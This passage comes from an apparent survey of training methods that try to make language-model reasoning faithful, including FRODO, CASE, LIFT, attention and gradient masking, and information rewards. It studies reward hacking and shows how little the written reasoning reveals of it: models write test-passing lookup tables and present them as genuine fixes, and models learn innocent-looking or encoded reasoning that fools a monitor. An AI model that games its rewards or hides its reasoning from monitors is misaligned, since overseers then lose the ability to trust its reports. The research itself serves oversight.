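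DPO trains the writing model on pairs of responses to prefer correct reasoning over counterfactual or irrelevant reasoning. This makes the model's reasoning more accurate, but this stage doesn't check how the answering model uses that reasoning.

That is the job of the answering model's loss. Let $c_w$ be the correct reasoning for prompt $p$ and $a_w$ its answer, and let $c_l$ and $a_l$ be the counterfactual versions. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

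$$L = -\lambda_1 \log \pi(a_w \mid p, c_w) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log \pi(a_l \mid p, c_l) \;+\; \lambda_3 \max(0,\; m - \text{IE}).$$

The first term is ordinary training on the correct answer. The second trains the model to give the wrong answer when the reasoning supports it, so a model that answers from the question alone cannot do well on both. The third uses an indirect effect,

$$\text{IE} = h(p, c_w, a_w) - h(p, c_l, a_w),$$

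where $h$ is the model's raw score for an answer. It measures how much the correct answer loses when counterfactual reasoning replaces the correct reasoning. If the score falls from 4.0 to 3.5, IE is 0.5. With a margin $m$ of 1 the term is also 0.5, and it reaches zero once the gap is at least 1.

Paul and colleagues print this term as $\max(0, \text{IE} + m)$, which would do the opposite. Minimizing it would shrink the gap and then reverse it, until the correct answer scored higher after the wrong reasoning. Removing the term made their model less sensitive to the reasoning, so they probably ran the standard form above.

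They measured that sensitivity by giving the answering model correct and counterfactual reasoning from GPT-4 and recording how many percentage points its accuracy fell with the counterfactual reasoning. They call this drop the controlled indirect effect. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, and QuaRel asks about relationships such as the one between roughness and heat.

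| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning with reasoning | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual term | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the margin term | 36.2 | 30.6 |

The counterfactual term contributes most, and it also improves accuracy. Removing it lowered a 770-million-parameter model's accuracy by an average of 3.1 points across four datasets, compared with 2.8 points for removing the margin term and 1.9 for removing DPO.

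The gain on QuaRel is small, perhaps because the reasoning for multiple-choice questions often contains the answer and ordinary fine-tuning already teaches the model to copy it. The gain on StrategyQA may partly reflect higher accuracy, since a model's accuracy can fall further when it starts higher. With its own reasoning, FRODO answered 82.1% of StrategyQA questions correctly, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

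With FRODO, too, the answering model can still bypass the written reasoning, because it reads the question. When Wang and colleagues used FRODO to train newer 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the results varied widely. On ARC-Challenge, the harder set of grade-school science questions, replacing the reasoning with dots changed 48% of answers for Llama 3.1 8B but only 7% for Qwen3-8B, down from 47% before FRODO training.

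### CASE: four versions of each question

CASE trains a single model, which writes the reasoning and then answers. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write reasoning for each training question, kept the cases with correct answers, and built three altered datasets from them. A question from ARC-Challenge asks which change in Earth's surface is most directly related to the water cycle. The options are (A) deposition of sediments, (B) uplifting of a mountain, (C) formation of ocean trenches and (D) movement of tectonic plates. With invented reasoning, the four versions might look like this:

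| Dataset | Prompt | Reasoning | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Question and options | Rain and rivers wear down rock and drop the sediment elsewhere, so deposition fits best. | A |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Question and options | Water seeps into faults and lets plates slide, so plate movement fits best. | D |
| Biased instruction | Question and options, plus "An MIT professor believes the answer is B" | Same as standard | A |
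| Empty instruction | Options only | Same as standard | A |

Each altered dataset supplies one of the three losses that Wang and colleagues derive from their information bounds.

On the standard data the loss scores both the reasoning and the answer. On the other three it scores only the answer tokens. Otherwise the counterfactual set would train the model to write arguments for wrong answers, and the empty set would train it to write about a question it cannot see. With $c'$ and $a'$ for the counterfactual reasoning and answer, $p'$ for the biased prompt and $\varnothing$ for the empty one, the loss for one question is

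$$L = -\log \pi(c \mid p) - \log \pi(a \mid p, c) - \log \pi(a' \mid p, c') - \log \pi(a \mid p', c) - \log \pi(a \mid \varnothing, c).$$

Training leaves the model able to read the question while it answers, so CASE adds a mask at inference. In a transformer, each token draws information from earlier ones through attention, which gives every earlier position a score and turns the scores into weights. CASE sets the score to $-\infty$ wherever an answer token would attend to a question token, in every layer, and the weight becomes zero. The model still reads the question normally while it writes the reasoning. (Other methods apply a mask during reinforcement learning.)

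The mask leaves the answer options visible in multiple-choice questions, because the model has to turn its conclusion into a letter. In true/false questions it covers only 80% of the question's tokens, because without the claim, the reasoning may not be enough to determine whether the answer is "true" or "false".

### What the losses and the mask each contribute

Wang and colleagues tested CASE on the easy and challenging ARC science sets, StrategyQA, and LogiQA, the logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam. Besides the filler-token and early-answering tests, they measured how often the answer changes when counterfactual reasoning replaces the model's own, and how often it changes when a counterfactual question replaces the original but the reasoning stays the same. They call these rates the controlled indirect and direct effects. The indirect rate is not comparable with FRODO's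 scores, which are losses of accuracy. Averages over the four datasets show what each part of the method does:

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Filler tokens | Early answering | Reasoning swapped | Question swapped (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained | 71.1% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| | Losses only | 77.3% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | Mask only | 71.1% | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
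| | Both | 77.7% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 78.6% | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| | Losses only | 80.4% | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| | Mask only | 78.4% | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| | Both | 80.1% | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Untrained | 61.3% | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| | Losses only | 67.2% | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| | Mask only | 58.8% | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
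| | Both | 67.0% | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The losses improved both swap tests in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But the filler-token score fell in eight of the 12, and the early-answering score never rose by more than 0.024. The losses therefore made the models follow reasoning that supports a different answer, but did not make the reasoning necessary for their answers. The swap test also closely resembles the training, because the counterfactual reasoning for both came from the same prompt to DeepSeek-V3.2.

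Even untrained models can follow reasoning that they don't need. On the easy science questions, untrained Llama changed only 4% of its answers when dots replaced the reasoning, so it could answer almost all of these questions without it. Yet it changed 96% of its answers when the reasoning supported another option.

Most of the gain on filler tokens and early answering comes from the mask, and much of it is mechanical, because a model that can see neither the question nor any reasoning has little information except the answer options. A random guess among four options would change the answer about 75% of the time, and the masked models changed 51% to 70% of answers on the two science sets. These scores confirm that the mask blocks a route to the answer, but they are weaker evidence that the model uses the content of its reasoning.

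On StrategyQA, the full method made both models more sensitive to a changed question, with the rate rising from 0.38 to 0.48 for Llama and from 0.20 to 0.37 for Qwen. Wang and colleagues also varied how much of the question the mask covers. For the trained Llama model, changing the question changed 23% of answers with no mask and 65% with the whole question masked. Sampling noise cannot explain the 65% figure, since two samples from a yes/no model that is right 71% of the time would disagree in at most about 41% of cases. The changed question most likely affects the answer through the internal states at the reasoning tokens, which the mask leaves in place.

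CASE averages 74.88% accuracy on these benchmarks, about the same as the 74.80% average for the best competing method in each setting. On the science questions, the mask alone lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 5 to 6 points, but training recovered the loss. However, the chains are short, and Wang and colleagues capped training sequences at 1,024 tokens, so the results may not hold for models that reason over thousands of tokens.

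Their main result is an average improvement of 37% in overall faithfulness across the 12 settings, measured against the strongest competitor in each. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four test scores, with the last one reversed so that higher is better. A geometric mean rises fastest when one component starts near zero, as early answering does on the science questions. The gain for Qwen was 66% on ARC-Challenge and 8% on LogiQA.

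The 37% figure is for models trained and tested on the same dataset. When Wang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, CASE beat the strongest competitor by 61% on average and the untrained model by 102%. The mask accounts for most of this gain as well, since it works the same way on any dataset. After training on StrategyQA, Llama with CASE scored 0.614 on the easy science questions, compared with 0.627 for Llama with the mask and no training. Training did raise the other two models' scores, from 0.580 to 0.626 for Qwen and from 0.647 to 0.696 for the DeepSeek model.

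### Obeying wrong reasoning

A model trained to follow its reasoning will also follow wrong reasoning. FRODO and CASE explicitly train models to do this, since each includes a term that rewards the wrong answer when the reasoning supports it.

Paul and colleagues' own measurements show that an edit test can penalize a model for correcting faulty reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they changed the numbers in each problem, had the model reason about the new version, and then supplied that reasoning with the original problem. ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 56 percentage points and GPT-4's by 21. By this test, ChatGPT's answers depend far more on its reasoning. But GPT-4 often treated the supplied steps as incorrect and continued with correct ones, which is what a user would want.

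Models are already poor at recovering from bad reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted bad passages into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the models could recognize a passage about a different question as irrelevant when it was shown to them. When the same passage appeared as the start of their own reasoning, they tended to continue it, and their accuracy fell sharply. Larger models recovered less well than smaller ones from short irrelevant passages. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after incorrect reasoning helped a good deal, but accuracy stayed far below what the models achieved from scratch. A loss that rewards models for following the written reasoning could make this weakness worse.

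The best reply is that a model can correct an error and still be faithful if it writes the correction down. Suppose the model in the TV example reads "20%", writes that the figure should be 24%, and answers 7.2%. Its answer follows from the corrected reasoning, and a reader can see why. If the model answers 7.2% but leaves the 20% uncorrected, the text no longer explains the answer.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) planted wrong numbers in the reasoning of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on math word problems, and found both faithful and silent recoveries. They labeled every response by hand and counted a recovery as faithful if the model explicitly identified the error. Asking the models to notice and fix mistakes increased faithful recoveries in all three and generally reduced silent ones. When the errors were larger, GPT-4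 made more faithful recoveries and fewer silent ones, but Claude's silent recoveries rose sharply. Since the same change can affect the two kinds of recovery differently, training might be able to encourage one without the other.

CASE is compatible with this in principle, because on altered reasoning it scores only the final answer and does not penalize a model for correcting the reasoning before it ends. A model could learn to fix mistakes while it reasons and then give the answer that follows from the corrected text. But Wang and colleagues tested models by replacing or truncating finished reasoning and then asking for an answer, so their tests don't show whether a CASE-trained model still corrects itself while reasoning.

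The objection applies more strongly to the related method in *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), which replaces one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact, lets the model continue, and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer drops. The model then trains on continuations with a drop between 0.5 and 8. Continuations with a smaller drop typically ignore the replaced step or correct it, so the filter removes open corrections along with silent ones. Without training on correct answers, Qwen3-8B had an average drop of 3.14 on GSM8K, but its accuracy was 39%. Adding that training gave a drop of 1.33 and an accuracy of 87%. Fine-tuning only on answers gave a drop of 0.58 and an accuracy of 90%.

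To restore accuracy in LIFT, Swaroop and colleagues append the correct answer to many of the derailed continuations and train on those too. This conflicts with tying the answer to the reasoning, because it rewards silent recovery, in which the model answers correctly after reasoning that points elsewhere. The trained models still became more sensitive to truncation, which LIFT does not train on, so the method does more than teach a reaction to irrelevant facts.

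An edit-based loss could avoid the problem by penalizing only silent recoveries, but this would require a way to tell the two kinds of recovery apart at scale. Yee and colleagues tried to automate their labeling with a language model but could not make it accurate enough.

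## Blocking shortcuts from prompt to answer during reinforcement learning

FRODO, CASE and LIFT all train on altered reasoning. Jia and colleagues instead change reinforcement learning itself, so they need no altered examples. The model writes its own responses, a checker rewards them, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages as usual. They change only the parameter update, which is meant to strengthen the route through the reasoning and not the direct route from prompt to answer. Because the reward stays the same, training needs no second model to judge or simulate anything.

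### Four changes to the update

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, its internal state, at every token position, and each position draws on earlier ones through attention. To update the model, the training program runs it on a stored response and calculates a loss. It then works backward through that calculation to find the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

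The *update mask* removes the answer's view of the prompt while the program calculates the loss. If $z_{ij}$ is the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$, the program sets

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow -\infty \quad \text{for all } i \in A,\ j \in P.$$

Unlike CASE, which applies the same mask when the finished model answers, this method applies it only during training, so the finished model can still read the prompt. This creates a mismatch because the model wrote its response with the prompt visible, but the update scores the answer as if the prompt were hidden.

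The *gradient mask* avoids the mismatch by leaving the loss calculation alone and blocking only the backward step. Wherever an answer token attends to a prompt token, the program wraps the score in a stop-gradient:

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow \text{sg}(z_{ij}) \quad \text{for all } i \in A,\ j \in P.$$

The stop-gradient operator $\text{sg}$ returns its input unchanged, but the program treats that value as a constant when it computes gradients. The model can still use the prompt to produce the answer, but the update does not directly reinforce that use.

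*CoT-only gradients* restrict which positions can change the parameters. Each linear layer multiplies its inputs $\mathbf{X}$ by a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and adds a constant $\mathbf{b}$. With $\mathbf{m}$ equal to 1 at reasoning positions and 0 elsewhere, the layer becomes

$$\mathbf{Y} = (\mathbf{X} \odot \mathbf{m})\mathbf{W} + (\mathbf{X} \odot (1 - \mathbf{m}))\,\text{sg}(\mathbf{W}) + \mathbf{b}.$$

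The output is the same as before, but the gradient is different. Suppose the weight is 5, a reasoning token has input 2 and an answer token has input 3. The outputs are 10 and 15 either way. The gradient of their sum with respect to the weight is normally 2 + 3 = 5, but here it is 2, because only the reasoning token contributes. The gradient of the answer's loss still reaches the reasoning positions through attention, so the model learns to make its reasoning more useful for the answer.

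*FACT* (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) makes the prompt less dependable. The program finds the small change to the prompt's internal states that would raise the loss fastest,

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}})\big|_{\delta = 0},$$

adds it to those states, and trains the model on the resulting loss. A shortcut that depends on fine details of the prompt should then work less well. But the reasoning tokens read the same disturbed states, so FACT does not single out the direct route.

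The reward does not score the reasoning, but this training can still change what the model writes there, probably because the update teaches the model to take its answer from the reasoning. Responses would then succeed more often when the reasoning contains what the answer needs, and the ordinary reward would reinforce those responses.

The methods' computational requirements differ a good deal. In the table, $s$ is the number of tokens, $n_h$ the number of attention heads, $L$ the number of layers, $d$ the width of the internal states, $p$ the prompt length and $\ell$ the layer where FACT adds its change.

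| Intervention | Extra compute | Extra memory | Works with FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | $O(s^2 n_h L)$ | $O(s^2 n_h L)$ | No |
| Gradient mask | $O(s^2 n_h L)$ | $O(s^2 n_h L)$ | No |
| CoT-only gradients | $O(s d^2 L)$ | $O(s d L)$ | Yes |
| FACT | $O((L - \ell) s d^2)$ | $O(p d)$ | Yes |

Both masks need the full grid of attention scores, which FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention, never stores. In Jia and colleagues' arithmetic task, the prompt and response together can have up to about 1,000 tokens, so the grid can have about a million scores per head and layer. Their largest math task allows about 11,000 tokens, or about 120 million scores per head and layer, and they found both masks infeasible there.

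### Measuring where the answer comes from

Jia and colleagues also needed to measure sufficiency, completeness and necessity without designing a new test for every task. For sufficiency they use $H_q(A \mid C)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains when a reference model $q$ reads the reasoning. For the other two they use attention masks, which give the model's answer distribution without access to the prompt or without access to the reasoning:

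$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid C)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid P)\big).$$

A low KL-DE means that hiding the prompt has little effect, which should indicate that the reasoning is complete. A high KL-Nec means that hiding the reasoning has a large effect, which should indicate that the reasoning is necessary.

The alternative is to use gradients. Let $g_t$ be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the input at token $t$, a measure of how sensitive the answer is to that token. With $S_P$, $S_C$ and $S_A$ for the sums of $g_t$ over the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, the two metrics are

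$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{S_P}{S_P + S_C + S_A}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{S_C}{S_P + S_C + S_A}.$$

These are the prompt's and the reasoning's shares of the total sensitivity. A larger share for one usually means a smaller share for the other, so they are not independent evidence. Each share also sums sensitivity over tokens, so a longer chain of thought can raise Grad-Nec even if no single token matters more.

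To validate the metrics, Jia and colleagues added hints to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four frontier models judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient metrics also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek higher.

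Jia and colleagues attribute the reversal to a bias in KL-Nec but don't identify the source of the bias. One possibility is that a model that openly follows a hint would still follow it when its reasoning is hidden from it, because the hint is still in the prompt. Its answer would then barely change, so KL-Nec would be low even though the reasoning was candid.

KL-DE has a different problem. It depends on how certain the model was to begin with. Suppose hiding the prompt lowers the probability of one of two answers by 9.9 percentage points. If the probability falls from 99.9% to 90%, KL-DE is about 0.10 nats, but if it falls from 60% to 50.1%, KL-DE is only 0.02 nats. Reinforcement learning tends to make models very certain, and on a model trained for code repair, KL-DE rose and fell with the model's certainty, while Grad-DE did not. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient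 metrics.

The validation is weak. With only two models to rank, a meaningless metric has an even chance of getting the order right. The judges also assessed disclosure, while the metrics measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

### Three experiments

In the arithmetic experiment, Gemma 3 1B learned to solve multiplication and division problems. Each prompt also included a guess attributed to a Stanford professor. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. Under ordinary GRPO, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but its reasoning seldom contained the guessed number. All four interventions made the number appear in the reasoning much more often. CoT-only gradients also seem to have reduced use of the shortcut, since they gave substantially higher accuracy than any other method on problems with a wrong guess. Overall accuracy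 stayed near 75% for ordinary training and most of the interventions.

If the guessed number appears in the reasoning, that is only weak evidence that the model disclosed using the professor's guess. A model that honestly works out the problem writes the same number when the guess is right. A model can also present a wrong guess as its own result and never mention the professor.

A further test gives better evidence that the answer came to depend on the reasoning. Jia and colleagues changed the guessed number either in the prompt or in the reasoning, for instance by doubling it or flipping its sign. They then compared how far each change shifted the answer distribution:

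$$\frac{|\text{KL}_{\text{CoT}}| - |\text{KL}_{\text{prompt}}|}{|\text{KL}_{\text{CoT}}| + |\text{KL}_{\text{prompt}}|}.$$

Shifts of 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of 0.5. A negative score means that the prompt matters more. The score fell further below zero during ordinary training. It stayed near or above zero with CoT-only gradients and both masks, while FACT was less consistently better than ordinary training.

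In the code repair experiment, Gemma 3 4B received faulty programs with some tests and was rewarded only for passing those tests. A model can pass them without solving the problem by writing a lookup table that maps the test inputs to the expected outputs. The interventions did not reduce this shortcut or improve the repairs. With every method, the pass rate on visible tests approached 100%, the pass rate on hidden tests leveled off at about 32%, and lookup tables became common.

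With ordinary training or the gradient mask, the reasoning almost never revealed the lookup table. CoT-only gradients, the update mask and FACT all raised disclosure substantially, and CoT-only gradients were the most stable. The pattern was the same for Gemma 3 12B.

The gradient mask may have failed because the model can still copy test inputs from the prompt into its answer. With the update mask, the answer's probability is computed without access to those inputs during the update, so a lookup table is probable only if the reasoning already contains them. Unlike the gradient mask, the update mask would therefore favor reasoning with the table written out.

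The experiment mainly measures disclosure with a rule that looks for lookup code in the reasoning. Jia and colleagues also asked a language model judge whether the reasoning revealed the strategy, and found the same trends. With CoT-only gradients, the judge classified nearly all the lookup-table solutions as disclosed. However, in the example that Jia and colleagues print, the reasoning from all three successful methods introduces the table as a "corrected version" of the program. A reader who checks the code can see the trick, but the surrounding text presents the table as a genuine fix.

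The third experiment tests whether the effect carries over to a shortcut absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B without hints on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 math problems, then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. They compared only ordinary training and CoT-only gradients. The two models were similarly accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. But among responses that followed a hint, the ordinarily trained model's reasoning reflected the hint less and less as training went on. With CoT-only gradients, implicit mentions leveled off at about 90% and explicit mentions held steady.

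This is the most encouraging of the three results because nothing in training rewarded writing about hints. However, only disclosure improved. Users would get wrong answers equally often from either model, but could more often find out why from the one that discloses more.

Rule-based checks can overcount or undercount disclosure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that a model may repeat a hint while reasoning independently, or repeat it in order to reject it. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared three checks on the changed answers from *Lie to Me* and found that the choice of check changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 when judge models reviewed the cases that a keyword search missed, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge.

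The result of a comparison between training methods could reverse in the same way. The code repair result is more reliable than the arithmetic result on disclosure, because a rule and a judge gave the same result for code repair, while the arithmetic result relies only on the search for a number.

### Deleting the question

An older method goes further than masking. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, delete the question once the model has written its reasoning, and the model has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. ("Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the reasoning.) The reward is

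$$R_\theta = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid c) - \ln \pi'(a \mid c'),$$

where $a$ is the correct answer, $c$ is the model's reasoning, and $c'$ is the reasoning of $\pi'$, a frozen copy of the untrained model. If the correct answer has a probability of 60% given the new reasoning and 10% given the old, the reward is $\ln 6$, or about 1.8.

The same parameters produce the reasoning and predict the answer, so the gradient has two parts:

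$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R_\theta] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(c \mid p) + \nabla_\theta R_\theta\big].$$

One part makes the model more likely to produce useful reasoning, and the other makes it better at getting an answer from that reasoning. A penalty for drifting from the untrained model's style discourages the model from reasoning in a private code.

In one question, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference between their weights. The trained model restates both facts in its reasoning, divides 120 by 10, and subtracts 12 from 120 to get 108. The restatement matters because the model has no further access to the question.

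Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward and with a version of it that keeps the question visible. MMLU tests general knowledge, SVAMP consists of simple math word problems, and the arithmetic task is to add 15 numbers.

| Dataset | Untrained | Question deleted | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
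| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Arithmetic | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Deleting the question reduces performance only slightly, except on MMLU and GSM8K. The large gains over the untrained model come partly from the setup, which allows only 50 to 150 tokens of reasoning. In the printed examples, the untrained model reaches the token limit before it gives an answer, so training partly taught the model to finish within the limit.

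Corrupting the reasoning, for example by deleting tokens or replacing characters, lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 25 percentage points more when the question was deleted than when it was visible. The extra loss was 11 points on SVAMP, 5 on GSM8K, 4 on MMLU and zero on arithmetic. As with CASE's mask, much of this extra loss is mechanical. On ARC-Challenge, the extra loss was 44 points when the start of the reasoning was removed and 7 when the end was removed, so the model may have named its answer early and justified it afterward.

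Viteri and colleagues also found that as training went on, the reasoning became more useful to other models, including the much older and smaller GPT-2. They take this as a sign that the reasoning is in ordinary language and not a private code, which seems right. But a plainly stated answer would be just as useful to GPT-2, so the result does not show that the steps leading to the answer mattered. The researchers claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer. The model could still settle on an answer while reading the question and then write a justification.

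Deletion has one advantage over masking. With deletion, the model rereads its reasoning without the question, so its internal states can contain only what the text contains, whereas masking keeps the states that the model computed while it could see the question. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches for CASE and found that masking gave better accuracy and better scores on their faithfulness tests, so deletion's stricter guarantee may come with worse performance.

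### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues instead add a term to the reward that estimates $I(C; A \mid P)$, the information that the reasoning provides about the output beyond what the prompt provides. GRPO already samples a group of responses to each prompt, 16 in their case. For response $i$, the estimate compares the probability of its output given its own reasoning with the average probability given all the reasoning in the group:

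$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid p, c_i) - \log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_\theta(a_i \mid p, c_k).$$

Suppose a group has four responses, and one output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 given the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.3, so the estimate is $\ln(0.8/0.3)$, or 0.98 nats. If the output is equally probable whichever reasoning precedes it, the estimate is zero. The program divides the estimate by the output's length, scales and caps the result, and adds it to the reward.

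They tested this with 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks, each with a flawed reward. In MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the reward depends on two visible tests, while a third stays hidden. In BigMath, the checker accepts any negative number as well as the correct answer. In Lean4, the model translates mathematical statements into the Lean proof language, and the reward requires only that the result compiles, so a trivial statement is enough. A monitor model reads the reasoning, and in some runs the trained model gets a higher reward when the monitor finds no sign of hacking.

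| Task | Reward | Responses that hack | Monitor accuracy | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 3.3% |
| | Task and monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 25.4% |
| | Task, monitor and information | 11.9% | 88.9% | 71.2% |
| BigMath | Task only | 99.1% | 31.9% | 0.6% |
| | Task and monitor | 96.9% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| | Task, monitor and information | 1.3% | 94.3% | 19.0% |
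| Lean4 | Task only | 85.1% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| | Task and monitor | 98.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| | Task, monitor and information | 25.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |

Rewarding the model for passing the monitor mostly taught it to hack while writing innocent-looking reasoning. On BigMath and Lean4, the reasoning became misleading even without that reward. Adding the information reward sharply reduced hacking. This makes sense because solving the problem earns both extra rewards, while a model that hacks loses the monitor's reward if it describes the hack and the information reward if it writes reasoning unrelated to the hack.

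The monitor's accuracy is less informative than it looks, because a monitor that approved every response would do about as well or better. On BigMath, where the hacking rate is 1.3%, it would be right 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the actual monitor. On MBPP it would be right 88.1% of the time, about the same as the actual monitor, and on Lean4 74%, well above the actual monitor. The table therefore shows much less use of the shortcut, but gives little evidence about whether the remaining hacks are disclosed.

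A judge model's ratings are better evidence about the text itself. The judge rated, from 0 to 4, how completely the reasoning covers what the output needs. Compared with training on the task and monitor rewards, the information reward raised this score from 1.7 to 2.6 on MBPP and from 1.0 to 2.5 on Lean4, but barely changed it on BigMath.

The method has some drawbacks. Training on a correct reward, which a developer would not normally have, gave 78.3% correct responses on MBPP, 23.6% on BigMath and 34.1% on Lean4. Anwar and colleagues also had to tune the scale and cap for each task. When the cap was too high, a 3-billion-parameter model produced degenerate outputs that earned the information reward but did not solve the problems.

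A model could easily earn this reward by copying the output into its reasoning. On Lean4, 53% of the trained model's reasoning traces contained the complete output, compared with none after training on the correct reward. Much of this copying looks like drafting, since the model sometimes revised the copied statement, and removing the copied text didn't change the monitor's accuracy. Anwar and colleagues also trained a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on GPQA. When the prompt explained that the grader rewards predictable answers, the share of reasoning traces that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. The estimated information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064, because repeating an answer adds little reward when the other responses in the group lead to the same answer.

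Nearly all the models in these experiments have between 1 and 12 billion parameters, which may make the methods look better than they are, because small models often have to write out their steps to get a problem right. Anwar and colleagues tested this with simple equations, rewarding models for answering correctly while making the monitor predict that they would fail. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to leave steps out, but its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60% because it made mistakes in the steps it no longer wrote. A 7-billion-parameter model fooled the monitor almost completely without that loss of accuracy. Even with the information reward added, the monitor wrongly rejected 80% of the larger model's reasoning. Jia and colleagues' results held for models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, but their training did not reward models for hiding anything.

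The equations also show that the information reward can be high for reasoning that only the model understands. In one run, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote encoded reasoning that the monitor could not follow. The model failed at the task, but this run had the highest information estimate of all, because the estimate uses the model's own probabilities and the model could decode its own reasoning. Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities instead, which would give no credit for text that only the model that wrote it understands, but they have not tested this.

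## Supervising reasoning in natural-language steps

The objectives described so far treat a chain of thought as one block of text. Structured reasoning supervision divides the reasoning into parts, labels each part and trains on the labels. If the parts are in ordinary language, the approach works even for questions that can't be written as programs, but a computer can't check a part by running it.

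### Units, labels and rewards

The developer first chooses what counts as a step, such as a sentence, a subquestion with its answer, or a condition extracted from the problem. Labels for the steps can come from people, a stronger model, or sampled continuations. In the last case, the model continues from a given step many times, and the label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. The developer then fine-tunes the model on reasoning that received good labels or rewards individual steps during reinforcement learning. People can't label steps as fast as a model in training writes them, so developers usually train a process reward model on a fixed set of labeled steps and use it to score new ones.

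For example, a baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls and sells 20, and the question is how many are left. Suppose GRPO samples three responses. An answer reward is 1 if the final answer is 16 and 0 otherwise. A simple step reward is 1 for each correct step and 0 for each wrong one, and these rewards are then normalized over all six steps.

| Response | First step | Second step | Answer | Advantage from the answer reward | Advantages from the step reward |
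|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 − 20 = 16 | 16 | +0.71 for both steps | +1 and +1 |
| B | 3 × 12 = 32 | 32 − 20 = 16 | 16 | +0.71 for both steps | −1 and −1 |
| C | 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 − 20 = 14 | 14 | −1.41 for both steps | +1 and −1 |

The answer reward reinforces the incorrect "3 × 12 = 32" in response B and discourages the correct "3 × 12 = 36" in response C, but the step reward fixes both problems.

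Labels from sampled continuations are easy to produce because they need only the final answer, but they can be high for unfaithful steps. A capable model that starts from "3 × 12 = 32" may correct the error without writing the correction and reach 16 in most of its attempts. The wrong step then gets a high label because the model doesn't rely on it.

Even perfect step labels don't show how the model reached its answer. Response A gets the full step reward whether the model calculated 16 in those two steps or had already computed it before writing anything.

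### Early experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared feedback on steps (process supervision) with feedback on final answers (outcome supervision). Outcome feedback was enough to achieve a low rate of wrong answers and needed fewer labels, but a low rate of wrong steps required process feedback or an approximation of it. By Young's account, Lightman and colleagues (2023) then showed that process supervision outperforms outcome supervision in mathematical reasoning. Both results concern correctness, and a step can be correct even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

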